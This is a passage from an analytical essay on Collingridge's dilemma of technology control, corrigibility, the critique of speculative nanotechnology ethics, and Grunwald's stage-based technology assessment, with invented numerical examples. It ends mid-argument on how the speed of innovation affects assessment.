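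Nordmann (2010), in *A forensics of wishing*, objects to the search for a solution. He argues that people always act in the present, without control over what comes later, so the dilemma merely describes the human situation. In his view, anyone who looks for the right moment to shape the future treats the future as something engineers can design. He thinks societies do better to try something new, watch what happens, adjust and watch again. Nordmann acknowledges in a footnote that Collingridge did not look for the answer in knowledge of the future either. Collingridge's advice was quite close to Nordmann's.

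### Preparing to be wrong

Collingridge started from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientists cannot prove their theories but make progress by finding errors in them. He thought that nobody can fully justify a decision in advance either, so a sensible person expects to make mistakes and prepares to correct them.

This put him at odds with Bayesian decision theory, in which people assign a probability to each possible outcome and choose the option with the highest expected gain. He thought the method suited decisions under risk, where people can list the outcomes and estimate how likely each one is. With a new technology, they decide under ignorance because they cannot list all the outcomes. Better forecasting will not solve this problem, so they should choose options they can correct.

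He used several terms for this, and an invented case makes them easier to tell apart. Suppose a city must choose between one large waste incinerator and several small treatment plants.

- Corrigibility is a property of decisions. A decision is highly corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, if the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and if they can put it right quickly at little expense. (In AI safety the same word describes a system that accepts correction.)
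- Control cost is what it costs to apply the remedy once a decision has proved mistaken. For the incinerator this might include paying off the loan and building a replacement. If the city cannot estimate the control cost, Collingridge advises it to prefer the option with low fixed costs, because it will then have less money sunk in a mistake.
- Controllability is broader than the ease of correcting a particular error. It concerns how effectively, cheaply and promptly society can change the direction of a technology. The city might easily fit a better filter to the incinerator and still be unable to switch from burning waste to recycling it.
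- Flexibility means keeping other options open. With several small plants, the city can convert one and keep the rest running.
- Insensitivity to error means that people can find and remedy a mistake in a short time, and that it makes "little difference to the final pay-off" compared with the right choice.

Collingridge regarded making decisions that are easy to correct, choosing systems that are easy to control and keeping options open as three descriptions of the same skill. The filter example suggests that they can differ, since a city may be able to correct every small fault in a system that it cannot replace.

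All of this depends on monitoring, which Collingridge defined as "scrutiny of a decision's real consequences with the aim of finding error". He wanted it to continue for as long as debate was possible, and to cover old technologies as well as new ones. Monitoring is meant to catch unnoticed harm, such as the damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer, but somebody still has to think of looking there.

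Collingridge admitted that corrigibility is usually expensive. A city that builds several small plants, for example, gives up the savings of a large one. In a passage that Croy quotes, Collingridge says that people pay for high corrigibility with "high control costs", but this wording can confuse two different expenses. The city pays for corrigibility when it makes the decision, whatever happens later, but it pays the control cost only if the decision turns out to be wrong.

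### An invented example with numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the incinerator (option A) is worth 100 to the city and would cost 80 to undo, while the small plants (option B) are worth 85 and would cost 10 to undo. For simplicity, suppose also that both options are equally likely to prove mistaken, and that a city that pays to undo its mistake still gets the benefit it wanted, minus the payment.

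| | No mistake | Mistake, then corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100 | 20 |
| Option B | 85 | 75 |

If *p* is the chance of a mistake, option A is worth 100 − 80*p* on average and option B is worth 85 − 10*p*. A is better when 70*p* is less than 15, which means *p* is below about 21%. If the city knew that the chance of a mistake was 5%, it should build the incinerator, which would be worth 96 on average against 84.5 for the small plants. At 40%, the small plants would be clearly better, at 81 against 68.

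The threshold depends on how much of the benefit the city loses if its choice is mistaken. If it loses all of the benefit (the 100 or the 85) and must also pay to undo the choice, A is better only when *p* is below about 18%.

Collingridge was interested in the case where the city has no idea what *p* is and so cannot calculate either average. The table still shows that choosing B leaves the city 15 worse off if nothing goes wrong, while choosing A leaves it 55 worse off if something does. Collingridge would choose B and accept the possible loss of 15, much as a householder buys insurance. He thought people could judge flexibility "from the system itself", without knowing how the system would interact with its surroundings.

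A Bayesian would reply that a city that chooses B is acting as if *p* were above 21%, and should ask whether it believes this. Croy makes the related objection that the certainty of mistakes does not justify sacrificing much for corrigibility, because the mistakes may be rare or trivial. To justify the sacrifice, the city has to predict that they will be frequent or serious enough, and Collingridge had ruled out such predictions.

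Croy also argues that nobody can measure the cost of correcting a technology while it is new. In 1908 people had neither the foresight nor the equipment to monitor air pollution from cars, so they could not have estimated what monitoring would cost. This is a serious problem for the example. If undoing option B actually costs 70, the city saves only 10 on corrections by choosing it, less than the 15 it gives up. A is then better whatever the chance of a mistake, as it is for any correction cost for B above 65.

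Croy is right that Collingridge cannot do without prediction altogether. But predicting that a large incinerator will be harder to abandon than a small plant is much easier than predicting how either will affect the city, because there have been many large projects to learn from. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), interpret him this way, and write that the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes may come from a class of similar decisions. So Collingridge's advice is reasonable when the options plainly differ in size and fixed cost, but much less useful when there is nothing comparable to learn from.

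Croy settles for a more modest rule, that at least some of the options under development should be corrigible. He applies it to the teaching software of the 1990s. Expert systems made decisions themselves, and one replaced graduate teaching assistants in evaluating students' work. Decision support systems gave teachers information and left the decision to them. Croy thought decision support systems were easier to correct because teachers can adapt to unusual students and learn from a single case. He assumed that computers did not rival human judgment, which is much less safe to assume now than it was in 1996. But there is another reason to prefer decision support systems, even if computers judge better. A school whose teachers still do the marking has people who can take over if the software fails.

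### What makes mistakes hard to correct

Entrenchment is the best known obstacle that Collingridge described. Once other technologies and habits depend on a technology, people cannot change it without changing those too. In the invented city, developers might connect thousands of homes to the incinerator's waste heat. These connections would raise the cost of undoing the project well above 80, although the city council never decided to make them.

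Competition between companies, countries or blocs of countries is another obstacle. Collingridge argued that it can reduce the number of options and make influential people less critical, because once everyone believes that one technology will dominate, they compete to improve it and stop exploring alternatives. Each competitor may have good reason to do this, since a company that pauses to consider alternatives risks falling behind.

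Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners do not know how much electricity people will want, so they make a generous forecast to be safe and build more large, conventional power stations to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, so demand rises as forecast and the planners appear to have been right.

The planners also worry much more about failing to meet the forecast demand than about building capacity that nobody needs. Decentralised supply and investment in efficiency therefore seem riskier to them than another large station. This case is difficult for anyone who relies on monitoring, because the planners could compare every forecast with the outcome and never find a mistake. To find one, they would have to ask what demand would have been if they had built less.

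Collingridge called the next obstacle dogmatism, meaning the ways people with an interest in a technology protect it from criticism. He thought experts were central to this. In his view, they tended to be too optimistic and too technical, and to serve the governments and large organisations that commissioned their work.

Collingridge gave the example of Robert Kehoe, who was the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s and whose findings came to determine a limit for safe exposure that was wrong. Genus and Stirling call the domination of a research field by a few experts the "Kehoe problem". It makes decisions less corrigible because hardly anyone is in a position to discover a mistake. Collingridge argued that unequal funding and official secrecy also hide expert bias. Unequal funding gives some interests much better access to expertise than others, and secrecy keeps important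 facts from critics.

Collingridge thought officials should expect experts to disagree, and he saw nothing wrong with scientists acting as advocates for a policy. He did not expect to find neutral experts who could replace the biased ones. In his later work he wanted opposing groups to share power and learn by trial and error, each with a veto. This would make it harder for one group to force through a mistake, but a group that profits from an existing mistake can also use its veto to block a correction.

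Large scale was the last obstacle, and the one he studied most. His cases included high-rise blocks built from prefabricated parts, large irrigation schemes in developing countries, the American space shuttle and nuclear power. He looked for four warning signs: a long lead time, large units, high capital costs and a need for specialised infrastructure. A long lead time matters because if a plant takes ten years to build, its owners may not discover a basic mistake until they have ordered several more.

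Nuclear power has all four. In *Technology in the Policy Process* (1983), Collingridge examined the nuclear programmes of Britain, the United States and France. He found the breeder reactor, which is designed to produce more fuel than it uses, even less flexible than ordinary reactors, and wanted governments to stop developing it. The book shows well how a country becomes committed to such a technology. It is less convincing about how to prevent this, because governments may have known nuclear power was inflexible when they chose it. Large plants that depend on experts and heavy investment suit a state that wants central control.

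Collingridge concluded that societies should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. He was following the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought governments do better by making small changes, with the affected groups adjusting to one another, than by planning everything from the centre.

This is his most demanding claim and probably the hardest to defend. Liebert and Schmidt suspect that taking his criteria seriously might stop people developing new technologies altogether. That seems exaggerated, since a small, cheap technology would easily meet them. Urgency is the more serious problem. Croy mentions the search for a cure for AIDS, where it may be reasonable to accept less flexibility to go faster. Genus and Stirling raise the same difficulty about climate change, which seems to call for rapid change on a very large scale. They suggest that small steps can add up to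 a transformation, but admit that the tension remains.

### Often cited, seldom used

Writers on responsible innovation have taken up little of this. Genus and Stirling found that they cite Collingridge often but engage with him very little, a conclusion based on a critical reading of the literature rather than a systematic count of citations. Most of the writers they discuss quote the dilemma to show why early intervention matters. Some of the more detailed accounts also discuss corrigibility, which had some influence on the idea that innovators should be responsive to new information. But writers in the field generally leave out competition, expert dogmatism and the problems of scale.

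These omissions affect what people think should be done about the dilemma. According to Genus and Stirling, people usually argue that researchers can overcome it by reflecting more on their work and involving the public earlier. Both measures are meant mainly to improve early knowledge. Collingridge thought that early knowledge would always be inadequate, and he would have asked whether anyone could still withdraw the technology if the public changed its mind. For example, a company could consult the public well about an incinerator and still leave the city unable to close it for forty years.

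He also wanted people to keep several options open, which raises the question of which technology to develop. Genus and Stirling complain that European innovation policy typically starts with technologies that established interests already favour and then looks for social problems to solve with them. If responsible innovation begins only after that choice, its practitioners can improve the chosen technology but have little chance to question it.

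Collingridge's answer also helps with the problem in Grunwald's account that nobody can be responsible for entirely unknown future impacts. Genus and Stirling argue that innovators can be accountable for the present qualities of their work, such as openness, flexibility and reversibility. An engineer who cannot know what a product will do in twenty years can still be responsible today for designing it so that it can be withdrawn. Croy's doubts about measuring reversibility apply here too, but people can at least debate how reversible an existing design is.

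### Technology, society and the people affected

Some critics, including Ron Johnston in 1984, accused Collingridge of separating technology from society, as if technology were an object that society controls from outside. Collingridge replied in 1985 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". Genus and Stirling find the reply somewhat defensive.

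Collingridge's case studies partly support him. The hedging circle involves planners' fears and consumers' habits as much as power stations. But his test for flexibility does make the separation that the critics complain about, because he wanted to judge a system without regard to its surroundings, which is where entrenchment happens. A small, cheap device can become very hard to withdraw if millions of people arrange their lives around it, and someone who looked only at the device would have called it flexible.

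The other main criticism, made by Genus and Stirling, is that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say but gave no guidance on how to identify them in advance or how they could get their way against more powerful groups. He mostly analysed cases in which affected people had been left out. This omission matters for his own test because the choice of whose losses to include affects whether a decision counts as a mistake and how much it costs to undo. The council might put the cost of closing the incinerator at 80, while the people living next to it think keeping it open costs more.

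## What can be known about a technology's future

Collingridge advised people to prepare for mistakes because he thought they could not foresee a new technology's effects in any detail. In the early 2000s, by contrast, many writers on the ethics of nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules) discussed machines that read thoughts, the defeat of ageing and a right to enhanced brains, although nobody knew whether the technology for any of these could be built. Critics called this speculative ethics, meaning moral argument that treats a merely possible technology as more or less certain to arrive.

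### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann (2007) noticed in *If and Then* that some arguments about a technology's future begin with a possible development and end with a consequence that people must deal with now. By the end, the development is no longer presented as only a possibility.

His clearest example is life extension. If doctors could ever halt ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the shortened version of the argument, anyone who doubts the research today is already complicit in murder. People would therefore have to support the research now, however unlikely it is to succeed, even though the original statement implies no obligation until the treatment exists. Logically, "if P, then Q" and "P is possible" show at most that Q is possible.

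A 1999 US government brochure also turned a promise into a problem, though in a milder form. Within three sentences, it mentioned the claim that nanotechnology in biology would lengthen people's lives, added that longer lives would mean more people, and raised the question of how many more the Earth could sustain.

Nordmann objected to speculative ethics partly because people have limited attention for ethical questions. While ethicists debated mind-reading machines, surgeons were already using deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes influence a patient's movements and mood at the flick of a switch. He contrasted speculative ethics with the response to global warming, where people made sure the trend was real before looking for ways to slow it.

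He also argued that radical human enhancement is unintelligible as a goal, because nobody is in a position to judge that a different kind of human being would be better. This is less convincing, because a school can ask whether memory implants would make exams unfair without deciding what an ideal human being is like.

Nordmann's harder problem is how to tell which futures are too incredible to discuss. He criticized the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence made a big assumption, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann accused him of treating an uncertain outcome as an equally likely one. But in the passage Nordmann quotes, Bostrom asked only that people take the possibility seriously. Nordmann's example is also less convincing now that parliamentary assessors in Germany are studying the risks of AI agents.

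Nordmann offers a better test than credibility, which is to look at the visions behind research that somebody is already funding. Machine intelligence would have passed that test in 2006, because governments and companies had funded research on it for decades.

### What a mere possibility can support

Hansson's *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005) examines the logic of the debates about nanotechnology. Risk analysts normally estimate the probability of a well-defined danger, such as a bomb going off by accident. This method was of little use for nanotechnology because nobody could list the possible outcomes, let alone estimate their probabilities. Hansson calls this "great uncertainty", and it is close to what Collingridge called ignorance.

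In this situation people fall back on what Hansson calls mere possibility arguments. In the negative form, someone argues that A can lead to B and B would be bad, so people should not do A. In the positive form, someone argues that A can lead to B and B would be good, so people should do A. A critic of nanotechnology could argue that it might produce brain implants for controlling people's behaviour. A supporter could answer that similar implants might let disabled people move again. If neither knows anything more, the two arguments are equally good and support opposite conclusions.

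Hansson proposes two tests. The test of alternative effects asks whether A could just as plausibly have an opposite effect of the same importance, as with the implants. The test of alternative causes asks whether B would be just as plausible without A. The fear of a "nano divide" between people with and without nanotechnology fails this second test, because almost any useful new technology could widen inequality. The hope that nanotechnology will make desalination cheap also fails it, since biotechnology or something else might do so instead. Failing a test removes the argument's force but does not prove the opposite conclusion, and Hansson points out that equally urgent possibilities on both sides only cancel each other out.

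Knowing that a technology could cause a disaster is not enough to justify giving it up, however large the disaster, because giving it up could also lead to a disaster that the technology would have prevented. Suppose that giving up the technology causes a loss *c*, that keeping it brings a chance *p* of a disaster with loss *L*, and that giving it up brings a chance *q* of another disaster of the same size. Giving it up is then worthwhile only if (*p* − *q*)*L* is greater than *c*. If *L* is a million times *c*, *p* has to exceed *q* by only a little more than one in a million, but a person who knows only that both disasters are possible does not know which is more likely.

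The mere possibility of harm is sometimes reason enough for caution, though rarely in decisions about a whole technology. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly made pistol, points it at his own head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Nobody has any reason to think the pistol is loaded, but he should still put it down. In the terms used above, *q* is zero and *c* is close to zero, because he loses nothing by stopping.

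Hansson (2011) built the two tests into a longer procedure in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*. Assessors collect possibilities that point in different directions, ask scientists to refute them or make them more specific where they can, and apply the tests to what remains. They then take a possibility more seriously if it involves something new, has no limits in space or time, or interferes with a complex system. Finally, they look for a course of action that they could defend in retrospect.

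These criteria of seriousness partly fill the gap in Grunwald's conditions for "business as usual". A refrigerator manufacturer using chlorofluorocarbons in 1960 could have met those conditions. But an assessor who knew only that these were very stable artificial gases could have expected them to build up in the atmosphere, a complex system with no borders. That would have been a good reason to study them, though not yet to ban them.

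### Clarifying concepts without guiding decisions

In 2010, Grunwald responded to criticism that implied much of the ethics of nanotechnology was a mistake. He argued that ethicists had misdescribed this work as applied ethics. In his view, applied ethics should help people make decisions, and reflection on a remote possibility cannot do that because too little is known. He called such reflection "explorative philosophy" and thought it could still clarify concepts and prepare questions. Before memory implants are available, for example, philosophers can ask where healing ends and enhancement begins.

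Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, defended speculation more warmly, arguing that it can reveal values and questions people would otherwise miss. Nordmann himself accepts thought experiments about immortality as a way for people to learn what they want, provided nobody mistakes them for foresight. The dispute is therefore narrower than its tone suggests and is mostly about what people may conclude from speculation.

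How much can be known also depends on the stage of the work. Brey (2012) points out that during fundamental research people may not know what devices will result, so reflection on their consequences "may be wholly speculative". Ethicists have more information once engineers are designing an actual device.

However, Grunwald's distinction between clarifying and guiding is hard to maintain in practice. If philosophers persuade a health ministry that a memory drug is a treatment rather than an enhancement, public insurers may have to pay for it. The ministry has then based a decision on work that only clarified a concept.

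### Taking a vision apart

Because people act on visions anyway, Grunwald wants assessors to examine how well founded they are. Vision assessment is the analysis of the knowledge, assumptions and values in a claim about a technological future. Nordmann also recommended it as the place for ethics to begin. Grunwald describes the following tasks:

1. Separate what people know from what they assume, and find out how the author combined the two.
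2. State what would have to happen for the vision to come true, and how long that would take.
3. Bring out the values involved, including the picture of human beings and society and the present problem that the technology is meant to solve.

The assumptions are easy to overlook. Futures Garden's *Present futures from Grunwald* lists two common kinds from Grunwald's work. One is that much of the world will carry on as before, and the other is ad hoc assumptions, which have no basis in knowledge.

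A prediction about brain–computer interfaces, which Nordmann quotes from a workshop's draft minutes, illustrates the method. Researchers had helped completely paralysed patients to spell words on a screen by concentrating. According to the minutes, the devices processed 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 by the time of the workshop. Nordmann, writing in about 2006, converts the 40 bits to five letters. The prediction was that, "assuming a similar rate of progress", the devices might match the speed of natural speech by 2020.

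Only two measurements are known here, and the forecast depends on what "a similar rate" means. If the devices' speed had risen by the same amount every year, it would have reached about 170 bits a minute in 2020, or roughly four words. If it had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, it would have matched ordinary speech, at about 150 words a minute, by around 2013. Neither calculation gives the workshop's date, so the forecast must rest on a further, unstated assumption.

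Speech-like communication of thought would also require electrodes that work safely for years and a much richer signal than the one used to select letters slowly. Nordmann thought no existing trend led towards it, since scientists had not shown that thoughts are objects in the brain that a machine could read.

He underestimated what was possible without reading thoughts. By 2023, research groups had used implants to decode attempted speech at 60 to 80 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The implants recorded the signals patients produced when they tried to move their mouths. An assessor in 2006 could hardly have predicted this, but could have said that the forecast depended on finding a signal of this kind.

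As for values, the minutes measure progress by speed. A paralysed patient might care as much about making few errors or keeping a remark private. An American report on converging technologies, which Nordmann also cites, described a future in which visual communication would sometimes replace spoken language when speed was a priority. That vision is for healthy people who want to get more out of their minds, so the good reasons for helping someone who cannot speak do not apply to it.

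In 2006, this assessment would have supported more research for paralysed patients, because the existing devices already helped them. It would not have given a funder a probability, or a reason to prepare for a society in which people stop talking.

### Kinds of knowledge and what they justify

Knowledge of the future is only part of what an assessor needs. Grunwald distinguishes five kinds of knowledge. An invented study of delivery drones in a city shows, in plain terms, what each covers:

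- Systems knowledge is about how things work now, such as how the drones fly and how shops currently deliver their goods.
- Prospective knowledge is about what may follow, such as how much noise 10,000 flights a day would cause.
- Normative knowledge is about which values and rules apply and how people can justify them, for instance when they decide how much noise residents should have to accept.
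- Hermeneutic knowledge is about what people mean by their claims. When a company promises a "frictionless city", an assessor may find that the phrase describes a city without delivery workers.
- Instrumental knowledge is about which measures would achieve a given aim, such as flight corridors or a limit on licences.

People test different kinds of knowledge about a technology in different ways. An engineer can measure the noise of one drone today, but not the noise of a fleet that does not exist yet. Instrumental knowledge, which is knowledge of how to achieve an aim, is useful only once somebody has chosen the aim. For example, a city that knows how to halve drone noise still has to decide whether that is quiet enough.

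Knowledge about the future is a special case because, as Grunwald says in the interview with Frigo, "we don't have any data from the future". Assessors instead use models and theories from fields such as economics and engineering. How much the results can justify depends on how closely the available pictures of the future agree.

A forecast says what will happen under stated conditions. If the causes are well understood and independent forecasts agree, it can justify choosing the best option for that one future. A grid operator can use such a forecast to decide which power stations to run tomorrow evening. Over longer periods, people respond to the forecast itself, as they did in Collingridge's hedging circle. *The Futures Circle* (Mehnert, 2024) gives the example of Moore's law, the expectation that a chip's computing power will double about every two years. It partly fulfilled itself because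 every chip maker feared falling behind rivals who believed in it.

Scenarios describe several possible futures, with no prediction of which will occur. They can justify a robust decision, meaning one that turns out acceptably in every scenario. For example, a region's electricity demand might grow by 10%, 40% or 90% by 2050. Laying thicker cables in a trench that workers have to dig anyway might pay off in all three cases, while a new power station might pay off only in the last. The scenarios justify the thicker cables only if there are good reasons to expect demand to stay within that range.

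Predictions about some new technologies range from paradise to catastrophe, and nobody can give good reasons for excluding either extreme. Neither a forecast nor a robust decision is possible in these cases. Researchers can still do hermeneutic analysis, which means interpreting the predictions and examining why people make them. Grunwald explains the disagreement by the variety of knowledge, values and hopes that people have today, or "the plurality of the present", a phrase that Futures Garden quotes. The analysis can justify conclusions about those differences, though not beliefs about what will happen, and can make public debate better informed.

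### Responsibility for stories about the future

Hermeneutic technology assessment studies what visions of a technology mean and what they reveal about the present. Grunwald set it out in a 2014 article and developed it in *Assigning meaning to NEST by technology futures* (2017), where NEST stands for new and emerging science and technology. He observes that success in a laboratory starts a public debate only when somebody connects the research with a story about society. Craig Venter, for example, presented synthetic biology as a solution to the world's energy problem. Human enhancement could likewise mean a fairer society, if it made up for natural disadvantages, or a harsher one, if people used it to compete for influential positions.

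Other people then dispute the story, add to it or propose a different one, and the next round starts from the understanding they reach. Grunwald calls this a hermeneutic circle, following the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer. He suggests that the circle for nanotechnology may have begun with a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman or with Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*.

Grunwald argues that people who tell such stories are responsible for them. They have their own purposes, and what they say can influence research funding, regulation and public acceptance long before any product exists. This avoids the problem he found in synthetic biology, where people could not be responsible for impacts that nobody could describe. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that people might lose control of nanotechnology. Whether or not that happens, one can ask whether he handled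 the warning responsibly, given its possible effect on the debate.

The same applies to assessors, who sometimes write scenarios themselves and often use other people's. Grunwald thinks their most important role with emerging technologies may be to criticise the meanings that enthusiasts propose and offer alternatives. He also wants citizens and affected groups to take part, because scientists and politicians should not decide alone what a technology means.

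Grunwald admits that Collingridge's dilemma may simply have moved elsewhere. Joy could not foresee what others would make of his warning, so it is unclear how far he should be held responsible for it. The history of nanotechnology also suggests that the first story may matter less than Grunwald supposes. Grunwald (2016) writes in *Understanding Nanotechnology* that people in the 1990s often used "nano" as a synonym for good science, because researchers promised to control materials down to the atom. Fears of disaster followed, and later a more ordinary discussion. The early enthusiasm may have helped to attract money, but it did not determine what the public later thought.

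#### The Futures Circle

Grunwald gave few instructions for such an analysis. He listed questions, such as where a vision comes from and what norms it conceals, and suggested methods ranging from discourse analysis to the study of artworks. Mehnert found the whole list overwhelming and tried to organize it with an order borrowed from the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who studied how stories draw on the world and then change it.

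Under "prefiguration", the analyst looks for the cultural ideas that a vision's creators took for granted. Mehnert cites Jasanoff and Kim's study of nuclear power, which the US government saw as a danger to contain and the South Korean government saw as a route to national growth. "Configuration" covers the form of the vision. A writer can say that everyone will be happy in the future, but a film-maker has to show what happiness looks like and what causes it. Science fiction also needs conflict, which helps explain why its technology so often turns out badly. Under "refiguration", the analyst asks what the vision changed, for example which alliances it created or how it altered the meaning of a word such as "mind". The changed ideas then influence the next vision.

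The workshop's prediction about brain–computer interfaces shows how much work each part requires. Its prefiguration is fairly easy to see, because its authors apparently expected brain research to progress as computer chips had. To describe its configuration, an analyst would note that one short passage in the minutes derives a date from two measurements. To find out whether the prediction changed anything, the analyst would have to go beyond the text and trace who read it and what they funded.

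The circle is therefore useful as a checklist of what analysts should look for, including effects as well as meanings. It is not yet a method in a stricter sense, because Mehnert offers it as an approach rather than a set of rules and gives no way to decide between two analysts who interpret the same vision differently. He also illustrates its parts mostly with different technologies, so it is still unclear how well the whole procedure works on a single case.

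### The dangers that interpretation cannot find

An analyst could explain why people feared that self-copying nanorobots would reduce the planet to "grey goo" and still not know whether nanoparticles damage the lungs. The habit of interpretation may even discourage checking, because someone used to treating alarming predictions as signs of present anxieties may not think to ask whether they are also correct.

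In the 2017 article, Grunwald argues that the study of meaning should accompany the assessment of consequences, not replace it. The German parliamentary office's 2003 study of nanotechnology offers some support for this, since it drew attention to toxicity when much of the ethical debate was about far more remote possibilities.

His answer assumes that assessors have time to study both what a vision means and what a product does. The same office already has to turn down most requests, so the first kind of study may displace the second. Nordmann's complaint about wasted attention applies here too, unless interpreting visions helps assessors choose better questions.

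Some real dangers can also fall into a gap between the two activities, because they look speculative at first and Grunwald wants the assessment of consequences to continue only where it does not become speculation. Hansson's procedure is more useful for these dangers because the assessor goes back to the scientists and asks what they could confirm or rule out. In 2003, for example, nobody knew the long-term effects of nanoparticles, but toxicologists knew how to start investigating them.

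## Grunwald's reply to the dilemma, tested on automated driving

Around 2000, assessors of nanotechnology had almost no data on its consequences. Authorities can now carry out ordinary environmental impact assessments of products made with it. Grunwald describes this change in the interview with Frigo and thinks the early, exploratory work helped make it possible. The example fits his general reply to Collingridge that assessors always have something useful to do, though what they can do changes as a technology matures.

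He first gave the reply in his 2010 response to the critics of speculative ethics, where he called the dilemma "exaggerated" and the choice between early and late ethics "a false alternative". In the interview he starts from a simple observation. If the dilemma were sound, technology assessment would be impossible, yet assessors do their work every day. He concludes that the dilemma must contain a false assumption, and he finds it in the strict division between early and late. His argument has roughly these steps:

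1. The dilemma allows for only two situations, one in which it is too early to know a technology's consequences and one in which it is too late to change them.
2. In practice, assessors always work somewhere between these extremes.
3. At every stage people know something, and there are methods suited to what they know.
4. Therefore, assessors can give useful guidance throughout a technology's development.

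The third step depends on matching methods to stages, which Grunwald does as follows.

| Stage | What people know | Suitable methods | What the work offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Nothing reliable about consequences | Explorative philosophy, hermeneutic technology assessment, vision assessment | Clearer concepts and a better understanding of the debate |
| Middle | Likely fields of application and possible products | Scenarios for introducing the innovation | Advice on the conditions that policymakers should set |
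| Later | Specific designs and plans | Constructive technology assessment, systems analysis, value sensitive design, responsible innovation | Foresight and ethical reflection for the engineers at work on the product |

Grunwald illustrates the difference with two cases. Whether companies may use nanoparticles to make food last longer is a concrete question about regulation, labelling, consumer protection and manufacturers' duties, so an assessor can set out alternatives for a decision. Early thinking about human enhancement can only clarify terms, show what would really be new and identify what is at stake. Grunwald says the same of climate engineering and care robots. With care robots, people had to ask what good care is before anyone could judge a product.

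The two cases also show that the dilemma has a weakness, which Grunwald does not spell out. In 2010, people used "nanotechnology" for both particles that were close to being sold in supermarkets and brain implants that nobody could build. It was too early to assess the implants and possibly getting late for the particles. Assessors therefore have to ask whether it is too early or too late for each use, because there is no single answer for "nanotechnology" as a whole.

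### Two related approaches

Grunwald names two other approaches that follow research as it develops. David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz introduced real-time technology assessment in 2002. In their model, social scientists work alongside natural scientists from the start of a research programme. They study how society dealt with comparable technologies in the past, map current research, follow what the public and the researchers think about it, and develop scenarios with the people affected. The assessment is called "real-time" because the social scientists continually report their results to the laboratories while the research can still change, rather than after it ends.

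Midstream modulation, which Grunwald calls "mid-term modulation", works on a smaller scale. Erik Fisher, Roop Mahajan and Carl Mitcham proposed it in 2006. They divided the life of a technology into three stages. Governments and companies decide what research to fund upstream, researchers carry it out midstream, and others regulate, sell and use the results downstream. In midstream modulation, an ethicist or social scientist spends time in the laboratory and asks about decisions as they come up. If a chemist is choosing a solvent, for example, the visitor may ask what other solvents would work, what the chemist took into account, and who will have to dispose of the waste. The chemist may then notice an unconscious influence on the choice, or a consideration they had overlooked, and choose differently.

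Neither real-time assessment nor midstream modulation requires a forecast of what the technology will do in twenty years. Real-time assessment covers a whole programme and includes the public, so participants can question the programme's goals. Midstream modulation can quickly change an experiment, but it starts after the laboratory has been funded. It therefore cannot do much about the complaint that responsible innovation begins only after established interests have chosen the technology.

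### How much of the dilemma remains

Grunwald concedes that reliable knowledge of consequences is not available at the first stage, and that this half of the dilemma "fully applies". He also says that explorative philosophy "does not assess technologies" and only prepares for later work. If so, the conclusion that technology assessment is possible throughout is true only if "assessment" is defined widely enough to include clarifying concepts. Collingridge could have accepted that, since clearer concepts do not provide the knowledge of effects that he thought was missing.

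Grunwald's scheme hardly addresses the other half of the dilemma. Even in its later stage, engineers are still working on designs, while Collingridge was most concerned about the years after that, when roads, suburbs and working lives depend on the car. Grunwald's call to keep monitoring products after release does apply to those years, but monitoring only reveals the harm, and somebody still has to pay to correct it.

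Nor does the fact that assessors do their work show that they alter the course of technology. An assessment office could publish good reports for decades while every technology developed exactly as it would have done anyway. Grunwald discusses influence in another answer and describes three ways in which an assessor who avoids recommending anything can still have some:

- Asking a question can draw attention to a problem. His example is a study by TAB, the German parliamentary office, of a long and widespread power cut, which he says had an effect before it was published.
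- An additional option can weaken the claim that there is no alternative, and it makes the existing options look different.
- Good arguments for and against each option can persuade the people who decide.

This is all plausible, though the example concerns an electricity system that had existed for a century, and Grunwald does not say what changed. He admits that his view presupposes that arguments matter in politics, and that some people will find this too idealistic. He also warns that assessors who work closely with engineers, particularly at the later stage, may lose their distance from the project, and that their partners may try to suppress an unwelcome result or remove them. Assessors are therefore most likely to influence a design in the setting where their independence is least secure.

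Grunwald's reply also addresses a stronger claim than Collingridge made. Grunwald takes him to have shown that assessment is impossible, and refutes this by pointing to existing assessments. But Collingridge wrote that once a technology is established, "control may still be possible", though "very difficult, expensive and slow". Many assessments, even some successful ones, are consistent with that. The argument does refute a popular version of the dilemma that people cite as a reason not to try.

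Grunwald and Collingridge disagree about trial and error, though Grunwald does not present it as a disagreement. He says in the interview that introducing technology this way "can no longer be considered responsible", because modern technologies have effects that spread across the world and may take decades to appear, as with asbestos. Collingridge recommended trial and error only for decisions that are easy to correct, so he would not have recommended it for asbestos. But where errors would be small and reversible, Grunwald would still want foresight first, while Collingridge would start on a small scale and watch what happens. For a new bus route, Collingridge's method seems clearly better, since a three-month trial costs little and the city would probably learn more from it than from a study.

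### When innovation moves faster than assessment

In the interview, Frigo asks whether the reply still holds when a technology develops very fast. Grunwald answers that digital tools and global competition shorten the time between innovations. Careful analysis, public deliberation and weighing alternatives take time, and the capacity for them could slowly disappear. Assessment would then "always be too late", and technological determinism would have come true. He adds that this is a possibility, not a prediction.

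A simple model shows the effect of speed. Suppose people need *k* years after a product's launch to learn enough about a harm, and another *a* years to assess it and decide what to do. Suppose also that *e* years after launch, too much depends on the product to change it at a reasonable cost. Society can act in time only if *k* + *a* is less than *e*.

With invented values of 3 years for *k*, 2 for *a* and 8 for *e*, the margin is three years. If the product spreads twice as fast, both the harm and the dependence may appear in half the time, which would make *k* 1.5 and *e* 4. The assessment still takes 2 years, so the margin shrinks to six months. At three times the original speed, *k* is 1 and *e* is about 2.7, and with the same 2-year assessment the decision comes four months too late.

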